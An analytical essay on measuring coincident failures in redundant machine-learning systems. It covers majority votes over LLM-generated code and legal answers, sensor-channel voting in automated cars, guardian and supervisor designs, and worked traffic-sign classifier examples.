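Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, proposed a measure of what voting achieves compared with what it could achieve. They had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt, and discarded any solution that failed three basic tests. A solution was reliable if it passed every remaining test for its problem. They then simulated votes and calculated *redundancy effectiveness*:

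(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of its members)

An effectiveness of 1 means that the vote was as reliable as it would be if its members failed independently, and 0 means that it was no more reliable than its average member. Individual solutions were 88% reliable on average. Votes among three were 90% reliable, with an effectiveness of 0.43, and votes among five were 91% reliable, with an effectiveness of 0.44. When all the solutions came from the same model, effectiveness fell to 0.27 for three and 0.24 for five.

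In these simulations, a vote passed a test if most of its members did. The calculation didn't compare outputs, so two different wrong answers counted against the vote as much as two matching ones. For the traffic signs, this rule gives an effectiveness of about 0.58, from (200 − 90) / (200 − 12). Effectiveness rises to 0.74 if only wrong majorities count as errors, and is 0.60 for hazardous errors alone.

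Effectiveness alone does not identify the most reliable group. Groups of three from one model were more reliable than mixed groups (92% against 90%) despite their lower effectiveness. Nogueira and colleagues explain that the strongest models passed the basic tests most often and so supplied many of the single-model groups. No combination was more reliable than the best model alone, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, at 98%. Pairing it with GPT-4.1-mini gave 97%.

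The measure is also too lenient for safety work. If each channel were wrong on 0.1% of demands and the vote on 0.001%, the vote's effectiveness would be 0.99, yet it would fail about three times as often as if the channels failed independently. A designer with a failure target needs to know how many errors remain, which is hard to see from this measure when the channels are already good.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

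Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 four-option questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 had an accuracy of 0.843, lower than the 0.905 of the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers conclude that "majority voting does not help" because the models fail together.

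That conclusion goes too far. The vote beat 11 of its 15 members and scored well above their average of 0.746. It lost to the four strongest, partly because of shared errors and partly because Gemini's vote counted no more than that of a model that got four questions in ten wrong. A vote among the strongest few would be a fairer test.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and they attribute the gap between this figure and the vote's accuracy to correlated errors. But if 15 models guessed independently at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵), so the 98.4% is not evidence that the group could answer the questions without guessing.

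Some shared errors come more from the questions than from the models. Of the ten hardest questions, two concern a government resolution that the models had not seen, one depends on a 2024 ruling too recent for their training data, and one contains the option "thirty percent (10%)". A count of coincident failures would include the errors on all four. The voting rule also matters, because with 15 voters and four options, the most common answer may have as few as five votes. A rule that requires eight could therefore score quite differently from one that accepts any plurality.

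### Voting on danger

The studies of programs and legal questions counted joint errors. For voting in vehicles, the published calculations mostly assume how often errors coincide.

In their 2017 safety model for Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three subsystems that each decide whether the current situation is dangerous. The car treats the situation as safe if at least two of them do. Because the answer is yes or no, the joint event that matters is any simultaneous error, and the designers count misses and ghosts separately. They assume that for every pair of subsystems

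P(both miss) ≤ c × P(one misses) × P(the other misses)

and that the same holds for ghosts. The constant c is an upper limit on the independence ratio. If each subsystem misses with a probability of at most p, and reports a ghost with a probability of at most p, then

P(the vote misses) ≤ 3cp²

P(the vote misses or reports a ghost) ≤ 6cp²

The factor of 3 comes from adding the three pairs without subtracting the cases in which all three fail. The same cautious method gives 72 wrong majorities for the traffic signs.

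Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours of driving. They argue that testing each subsystem separately on the order of 100,000 hours of data would be enough, instead of testing the whole system on a billion hours. If p is one in 100,000, the bound meets the target only if c is below about 1.7.

A value that low would be remarkable. At this error rate, a common-cause share of only 1%, the lowest that IEC's checklist gives for sensors, corresponds to a c of 1,000. The bound would then be 600 times the target. Even at that level of dependence, a test of 100,000 hours would have at most a 6% chance of containing a single joint error. The saving in test data therefore depends entirely on the value of c, which the smaller test can't measure.

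They argue for a small c from how the sensors work, without giving measurements. Radar copes with bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite weaknesses. The argument is weaker for camera and lidar because, as they accept, fog, heavy rain and snow affect both. They answer that in such weather a camera tends to miss objects while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there, so the errors go in different directions. This is plausible, but recordings from all the sensors over a few thousand hours of driving in fog would be better evidence.

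They add that a joint ghost detection in fog would do little harm, because a subsystem affected by fog would already have slowed the car. Slowing down makes the joint error less hazardous but not rarer, and it works only if the subsystem detects that its perception is degraded.

### Voting on safety constraints

BMW uses a vote of this kind to judge how the car is driving. Werling and colleagues describe a simplified design in which radar, camera and lidar channels each track a vehicle blocking part of the lane and check whether the car is keeping a safe distance from it. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two channels signal for one. BMW's actual system adds a channel that combines all the sensors and plans a comfortable drive. The system switches to a safe fallback trajectory if the car's current state violates the safety constraints of at least two individual sensor channels.

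Voting on constraints avoids the problem of comparing trajectories, because the channels only have to agree on whether the car is too close to a box, not on which side to pass it. However, very different errors can produce the same vote. If the radar places a blocking vehicle 10 metres too far away and the camera doesn't detect it, both channels may report no violation. Analysts should therefore count how often two channels miss the same violation, whatever each of them measured.

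In the simplified design, the car starts braking at the second-longest of the three detection distances. At 60 km/h, with the same delay and braking as in the 30-frame example, it needs about 25 metres to stop. If the channels detect the vehicle at 60, 22 and 20 metres, the vote triggers the brakes at 22 metres and the car hits the vehicle at about 23 km/h. Werling and colleagues keep the detection distance as a number because a pass mark at 25 metres would count this late detection as a complete failure, even though the car lost most of its speed before impact.

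From their example of three sensors that miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, they estimate miss probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the vote fails with a probability of about 0.000011. They calculate that testing the complete system to the same standard would take about 100,000 encounters instead of 1,000. If the sensors' misses overlapped as much as these probabilities allow, the vote would fail with a probability of about 0.003, some 270 times as high. They warn that the numbers in their examples are not fully realistic, so the 0.000011 illustrates the method and does not measure how often the vote fails in BMW's car.

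The rest of their method doesn't rely on plain independence. Engineers test which conditions affect each channel, such as the angle of the blocking vehicle, and build a model in which channels share those influences. Even a weak influence should stay in the model if it affects several channels, because it may make them fail together. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. The model accounts for shared difficulties that the engineers have thought of and measured, but not for a weakness that the channels share for a reason nobody listed.

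### Primary, guardian and fallback

Three systems that each estimate where a lane runs will almost never give exactly the same answer. Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, argue that a majority is undefined for such outputs. This is too strong, since a voter can use a comparison tolerance, but it is fair to look for a rule that doesn't need one. Theirs is called Primary-Guardian-Fallback:

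- The *primary* predicts where the lane is.
- The *guardian* checks whether the primary's prediction is valid. Like the supervisor in some two-channel systems, it judges an output without having to produce one.
- The *fallback* makes its own prediction of where the lane is.

The system uses the primary's prediction if the guardian accepts it and the fallback's prediction if the guardian rejects it. The guardian can err by accepting a wrong prediction or rejecting a right one.

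| Primary | Guardian | Fallback | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Right or wrong | Right |
| Right | Rejects (error) | Right | Right |
| Right | Rejects (error) | Wrong | Wrong |
| Wrong | Accepts (error) | Right or wrong | Wrong |
| Wrong | Rejects | Right | Right |
| Wrong | Rejects | Wrong | Wrong |

Three pairs of errors therefore defeat the system:

- the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its prediction;
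- the primary and the fallback are both wrong;
- the guardian rejects a right prediction and the fallback is wrong.

Let p be the primary's error rate, a the share of its wrong predictions that the guardian accepts, r the share of its right predictions that the guardian rejects, and f the fallback's error rate. If the fallback errs independently of the other two, the system is wrong with probability

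p·a + p(1 − a)·f + (1 − p)·r·f

If p, a, r and f all equal ε, this is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority vote among three independent channels. It agrees with the theorem in the slides, which gives an error of order ε² if the systems fail independently, each with probability at most ε.

The result here depends mostly on the independence condition. A guardian that accepts everything is wrong only when the primary is wrong, so its error rate equals the primary's and satisfies the limit of ε. But it accepts every wrong prediction, so the system is exactly as bad as the primary alone. When the primary is wrong, the guardian's only possible mistake is to accept the prediction, so its overall error rate is a poor measure of how well it protects the system.

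Suppose the primary is wrong on 200 of 10,000 stretches of road. The guardian accepts 30 of those wrong predictions and rejects 100 correct ones, so it is right 98.7% of the time but misses 15% of the primary's errors. The fallback is wrong on 34 of the 170 stretches where the guardian correctly rejects the primary, and on 5 of the 100 where the guardian wrongly rejects it. The system is therefore wrong on 30 + 34 + 5 = 69 stretches.

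All 30 wrong acceptances lead to system errors, but only 5 of the 100 wrong rejections do. If the guardian rejected ten more of the wrong predictions, the fallback would correct about eight of them. Ten fewer wrong rejections would prevent, on average, half a system error. A developer who improved the guardian's overall accuracy by making it accept more predictions could easily make the system worse.

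A system with a primary and a fallback can fail even when the two make different mistakes. If one places the lane a metre too far left and the other a metre too far right, the system still fails, because it uses one or the other and never compares them. In a vote on labels, two different wrong answers would produce a warning. For a primary and a fallback, analysts should therefore count all simultaneous errors, whether or not they match.

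The slides contain no test results on how often these pairs of errors occur. They include a second theorem about an artificial example, in which a majority vote of three separately trained sensor systems reaches an error on the order of ε², while one network trained on all the sensors stays near ε for a long time. The three systems' errors are independent by construction, so the example can't show that real cameras, radars and lidars err independently.

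Test drives could supply the missing figures if the car continuously recorded all three outputs, including the fallback's output when the system isn't using it. A log of only the guardian's rejections would omit its wrong acceptances. Finding those requires checking the predictions it accepted against an outside source, such as a detailed map.

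## What two-channel architectures need to know

Two channels can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, so the designer has to decide in advance how the system will respond. It can follow the more cautious output, switch to a fallback, or let one channel reject the other's output. Each rule fails under a different joint event, so the traffic-sign classifiers A and B have a different number of coincident failures under each one.

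### One-out-of-two: the more cautious output wins

For traffic signs, one-out-of-two means the car obeys the more cautious of the two labels. It is in danger only if both classifiers make a hazardous error on the same sign, whether or not their labels match. If A outputs 80 and B outputs 100 for a 60 sign, the car passes it at 80.

Both classifiers make a hazardous error on the same 12 photographs, so adding the second classifier removes 70% of a single classifier's 40 hazardous errors. But the car is needlessly cautious whenever either classifier errs on the side of caution. Each does so on 160 photographs and both do on 22, so the car is needlessly cautious on 160 + 160 − 22 = 298 photographs, nearly twice as many as with one classifier.

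The rule works only if the outputs can be ranked from more to less cautious. Speed limits can be, but "keep left" and "keep right" can't, and neither can two plans to pass a box on opposite sides. The problem hardly arises in a robot cell, because stopping the robot is almost always the cautious choice.

Engineers often express the benefit of a second channel as an improvement factor, the failure rate of one channel divided by that of the pair. For conventional software, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) concludes that a diverse pair fails ten to a hundred times less often on average, based on experiments that include a programming competition with many thousands of entrants. For the hazardous traffic-sign errors, the factor is 40/12, or 3.3.

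An unreliable second channel can also produce a huge factor. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) paired human-written programs with programs written by language models. On one task, pairing a human program with one from a small, locally run model gave a factor of more than 2.9 million. The paper calls this figure deceptive. The local model's program failed often, but rarely on the same inputs as the human one, and the pair's reliability came almost entirely from the human program.

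The choice of baseline can inflate the improvement factor in a similar way. Suppose B made 1,000 hazardous errors instead of 40 and still shared only 12 of them with A. The pair would be as dangerous as before, but its improvement factor over the average of its two members would rise from 3.3 to 43. Reporting the number of shared errors, which is 12 in both cases, avoids this problem.

### Two-out-of-two comparison: a disagreement triggers a fallback

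The only wrong outputs that get past the comparator are the 24 identical ones, and 8 of those are hazardous. The comparator sends 336 photographs to the fallback: 320 that only one classifier labelled correctly, and 16 to which the two gave different wrong labels.

With a safe fallback, the car is in danger on 8 photographs, compared with 12 under one-out-of-two, because the comparator catches the 4 on which both classifiers made hazardous errors with different labels. But a fallback isn't always safe. A railway signal can safely turn red, while a car that stops in the fast lane of a highway has not reached a safe state, as Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Safety Shell*.

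As a rough approximation, suppose every fallback and every needless slowdown has the same chance h of causing danger, for example because a lorry is following too closely. One-out-of-two then endangers the car on 12 + 298h photographs, and the comparison does so on 8 + 352h, where 352 is the 336 fallbacks plus the 16 photographs on which both classifiers output the same over-cautious label. The comparison is safer if h is below about 7%. That limit is lower if the fallback is a full stop and most needless slowdowns are mild.

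When no safe state exists, a designer may let a third model settle disagreements. If that model is classifier C, the third voter in the earlier majority vote, the arrangement is a plurality vote in which C breaks ties.

If the three classifiers share their errors evenly, C is wrong on 54 of the 336 photographs it receives. This 16% error rate is eight times C's overall rate of 2%, because A and B tend to disagree on signs that are also hard for C. Adding the 24 identical errors by A and B gives 78 wrong labels, as many as in the earlier plurality vote. A designer who tested C only on ordinary photographs would expect it to get about 7 of the 336 wrong.

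#### An early test with neural networks

Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tried the comparison on small neural networks with one- or two-bit weights. The networks classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset with 10,000 test images. Such a classifier always outputs a digit, even for an image it can't recognize, and Doran and Reif treat a wrong digit as a dangerous failure. The comparison adds a third result, "undecided", for when the networks' outputs differ.

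Two of the networks had the same design but different numerical precision. One was wrong on 0.42% of the images and the other on 0.39%. They gave the same wrong digit on 0.24% and different digits on 0.30%. It follows that both were wrong on 27 of the 10,000 images and gave the same digit on 24 of those. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one joint error would be expected.

The better network alone made 39 undetected errors, and the comparator reduced these only to 24. Pairing the first network with one of a simpler design, which was wrong on 1.51% of the images, left 17 undetected errors but raised disagreements from 30 to 152. The greater diversity helped, but much of it arose because the second network was less accurate.

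Doran and Reif also tried adding the two networks' scores and choosing the digit with the highest total. For the first pair, this gave 37 wrong digits and no warnings, while comparing the networks' outputs gave 24 wrong digits and 30 warnings. Adding scores produces more right answers, so it is the better choice for a system without a fallback. MNIST is an easy test and these networks were tiny even for 2020, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

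### Twenty-one pairs of object detectors

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find, on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. They tested all 21 pairs with two rules. The first keeps a box if either detector reports it, which is one-out-of-two for missed objects. The second keeps a box only if both report it, which is two-out-of-two without a fallback, because a box that only one detector reports is dropped.

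They also calculated two scores that don't depend on the rule. *Coverage* is 1 minus the proportion of objects on which both detectors are wrong, and *certainty* is 1 minus the proportion on which at least one is wrong. The objects include false detections as well as real objects, and both proportions are averages over images. A common-cause share follows from the two scores, because the errors of the two detectors add up to the errors they share plus the errors that at least one of them makes:

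share = 2(1 − coverage) / ((1 − coverage) + (1 − certainty))

| Pair | Coverage | Certainty | Common-cause share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD (different designs) | 0.929 | 0.678 | 36% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n (same family) | 0.855 | 0.768 | 77% |

These are the lowest and highest shares among the 21 pairs. Choosing detectors of different designs roughly halves the share, but even in the best pair, more than a third of one detector's errors coincide with the other's.

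Neither score is enough for a safety case, because both mix misses with false detections. If the system keeps every box that either detector reports, it loses a real object only when both miss it, but it also keeps every false detection. If it keeps only boxes that both report, it loses an object when either detector misses it, but keeps a false detection only when both make it. The 7% of joint errors by FCOS and SSD could be mostly misses or mostly false detections, which would have opposite implications for the two rules.

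Nagao and Machida describe coverage as the highest reliability any voting rule could reach. Each of these rules corrects one kind of single error and lets the other through, so neither can reach that reliability unless the kind it lets through is absent.

They also scored the combined output by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and false boxes. For every pair, keeping the boxes found by either detector scored higher than keeping only those found by both. The best pairs scored 0.591, but the RetinaNet detector alone scored 0.588. A second detector that adds almost nothing to this score could still prevent many dangerous misses, so a designer would need a separate count of the objects both detectors miss.

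Giving one detector images from a second camera, 30 centimetres to the left of the first, lowered its score from 0.522 to 0.436 under the lenient rule, although coverage rose from 0.806 to 0.845. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which used only objects visible from the first camera. The University of Tsukuba, summarising Machida's earlier reliability modelling, described varying both the models and their inputs as the most stable way to improve reliability. Nagao and Machida varied one at a time, so their experiment doesn't test that combination.

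### A model and its supervisor

In the third arrangement, the second channel is a supervisor that accepts or rejects the first channel's output, like the guardian in Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback design. A rejection triggers a fallback. The dangerous joint event occurs when the first channel makes a hazardous error and the supervisor accepts it.

Suppose the car has two candidate supervisors, P and Q, for classifier A.

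| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous errors by A that it accepts (of 40) | 4 | 30 |
| Benign errors by A that it accepts (of 160) | 56 | 30 |
| Right labels that it rejects (of 9,800) | 140 | 140 |
| Wrong verdicts in total | 200 | 200 |

Supervisors P and Q are each 98% accurate, and each accepts 60 wrong labels and calls for the fallback 280 times. They differ in the share of A's 40 hazardous errors they accept, which is 10% (4 errors) for P and 75% (30 errors) for Q. Multiplying the 40 hazardous errors by the supervisors' 2% error rate predicts 0.8 dangerous acceptances, which is too low by a factor of 5 for P and almost 40 for Q.

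A supervisor can itself be a trained model. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes one that takes the same inputs as the model it monitors and predicts the safety risk of that model's output. Because they share inputs, a dark or blurred image may mislead both.

#### When better training makes the car less safe

The acceptance rate depends on both channels, so it can change when only the model changes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a supervisor with its own lidar could trigger emergency braking. They measured the supervisor's *coverage*, the share of the network's would-be crashes that the supervisor prevents. A crash lowers coverage if the supervisor doesn't notice the obstacle or brakes too late.

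They saved the network at several stages of training and let each version drive the same trips without the supervisor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed each recorded trip with the supervisor's brakes enabled only in the last two seconds before the crash. If the brakes had been enabled throughout, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and they would have counted a success unrelated to detecting it.

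They found that improving the network could make the supervisor less effective, and that a round of training could make the network safer but the car less safe. In the traffic-sign example, suppose that retraining halves A's hazardous errors from 40 to 20. Most of the errors it removes are ones P would have caught, and it introduces a few that P accepts. If P accepts 6 of the 20, its acceptance rate has risen from 10% to 30%, and the system's dangerous errors from 4 to 6.

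For this reason, Terrosi and colleagues call it an illusory saving to test the supervisor once and multiply its miss rate by the hazard rate of each new model, although this would require much less driving. Their networks were at an early stage of training, so it is unclear how often the effect occurs in mature systems. They also left out crashes caused by the supervisor's braking. Such crashes could make the effect worse if a better-trained network learns bold manoeuvres that trigger the supervisor.

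#### Checking evidence instead of looking again

Chow, Richmond and colleagues, in *Certified Control*, argue that a supervisor with its own perception can't be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and keep the car safe in a wide range of ordinary conditions all at once. For example, a simple monitor that brakes only if a tenth of the lidar's points come back from close range would miss a motorcycle that reflects fewer, while a more sensitive one would brake for falling snow. Filtering out the snow needs software that is hard to verify.

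In their alternative, the main controller must supply evidence that the path is clear. It selects lidar points, each digitally signed by the sensor, and the supervisor checks only that they cover the lane densely enough. If the controller mistook a motorcycle for snow, the check should fail, because the motorcycle blocks the laser and the controller would have no points from behind it. The two channels could still fail together if an obstacle fitted between the points or the lidar was faulty. Chow and colleagues built the system on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow.

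### The Safety Shell

Hanselaar and colleagues were looking for a design that protects against *functional insufficiencies*, limitations of a system that cause danger in particular circumstances even though nothing has broken. They cite a study that attributed 69% of the disengagements it examined in automated-driving tests to functional insufficiencies and 14% to faults.

Many published designs pair a driving channel with a simpler safety channel that can only brake or restrict the car. In the Safety Shell, each channel is a complete driving system, with a *world model* (its picture of the surroundings) and a planner. An arbiter checks the plans ten times a second:

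1. It tests every channel's planned trajectory against every channel's world model and estimates the risk from the probability and severity of a collision.
2. For each risky plan, it calculates the last moment at which emergency braking would still avoid the danger.
3. If that moment is far enough away, it keeps the current channel, so that a brief error can correct itself.
4. As the moment approaches, it switches to another channel with a safe plan. If there is none, it brakes.

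In one simulated case, the preferred channel placed a pedestrian too far from the road, while the second channel detected that she was about to cross. The arbiter had 1.6 seconds left before it would need to brake, but its settings allowed a switch to the second channel only when 1.5 seconds remained. It switched a tenth of a second later, and the car drove on safely.

The check rejects a plan if either world model shows a danger, so the two models form a one-out-of-two arrangement for detecting hazards. The simulations, run at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h, show which joint event defeats this arrangement.

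| What went wrong | Collisions with two channels |
|---|---|
| One channel misperceived the scene or planned dangerously | 0% |
| Both wrongly predicted the same car's movement | 72% |
| Both missed or misplaced the same road user | 100% |
| Both planned dangerously, with correct world models | 0% |
| One missed a pedestrian, the other a car | 0% |

In the last two rows, both channels were wrong at the same time but the car stayed safe, so a count of simultaneous errors would include many harmless ones. The relevant event is both world models missing the same hazard on the car's path. An unaffected third channel prevented all the collisions in the second and third rows.

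The second complete channel also reduces the disruption caused by false detections. When the second channel falsely detected a pedestrian, a simpler design with a braking-only fallback braked at 8 m/s² and never finished the trip. The Safety Shell finished every trip and braked at only 0.2 m/s² when the false pedestrian was in its own lane.

Hanselaar and colleagues introduced the errors deliberately and otherwise gave the channels perfect world models, so the percentages measure the consequences of a joint failure, not how often one happens. They know of no method for estimating how much two channels' unknown weaknesses overlap, though an engineer would need that estimate most before relying on the design.

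### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes filtering the channels before combining them. Several trained perception models, using different sensors, each produce a list of objects. A voter excludes any model whose list differs too much from the others, and the system fuses the remaining lists into one. The voter compares only objects within a zone around the car that grows with the car's speed and braking distance, because models with different ranges would otherwise disagree constantly about distant objects.

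The design requires a majority of the models to confirm each object in the zone. If two of three models miss a pedestrian, the voter would discard the third model's correct detection. Braking for any object that at least one model detects would avoid this but would cause more false alarms.

A second monitor, also trained, looks for scenes unlike the training data. When it finds one, the car should switch from the trained models to conventional software that groups lidar points and fits simple shapes to them, such as cylinders for pedestrians.

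The test car, a Volkswagen ID.3, had only two perception models, so a majority vote could not settle a disagreement. The design therefore became a two-out-of-two comparison, with an emergency stop if the models disagreed. In a parking lot test, a box with a poster of a car on it stood in the road. The camera model labelled it a truck, the lidar model gave it no label, and the car stopped. The comparison would fail only if both models missed the same object in the zone or misjudged it in nearly the same way, and the demonstration included no such case.

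In the other demonstration, a person lay in the road. The second monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the perception model on the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. That is the intended result, but it also removes a layer of protection. If the retrained model misses someone lying in a slightly different position, the monitor may not raise an alarm either, because such scenes are no longer unfamiliar. Terrosi and colleagues warn about this effect, and a demonstration with one person in one posture can't rule it out.

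Aslam and colleagues call their evaluation qualitative. They tested the two monitors separately and did not validate the switch to the conventional software. That software takes over only in unusual scenes, so its error rate on ordinary roads would be of little use. Someone lying on the ground doesn't look much like an upright cylinder, so the scene that triggers the switch could be hard for the conventional software too.

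### The count for each arrangement

For each arrangement, the table gives the event to count in the 10,000 traffic-sign photographs and the mistake that results from simply counting simultaneous errors instead. That count is 40 for classifiers A and B, and 60 for A and a supervisor, where it is the number of wrong labels the supervisor accepts. It usually overstates the danger, but it is too low when a trained model serves as the fallback, because it leaves out that model's own errors.

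| Arrangement | Joint event to count | Example count | Result of using the plain count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-two | Both hazardously wrong, with any labels | 12 | Danger overstated 3.3 times |
| Comparison with a safe fallback | Same hazardous wrong label | 8 | Danger overstated 5 times |
| Comparison with classifier C as fallback | Same wrong label, or C wrong when A and B disagree | 78 | Wrong labels understated by about half |
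| Classifier A with supervisor P | P accepts a hazardous error | 4 | Danger overstated 15 times |
| Classifier A with supervisor Q | Q accepts a hazardous error | 30 | Danger overstated 2 times, and Q looks no worse than P |
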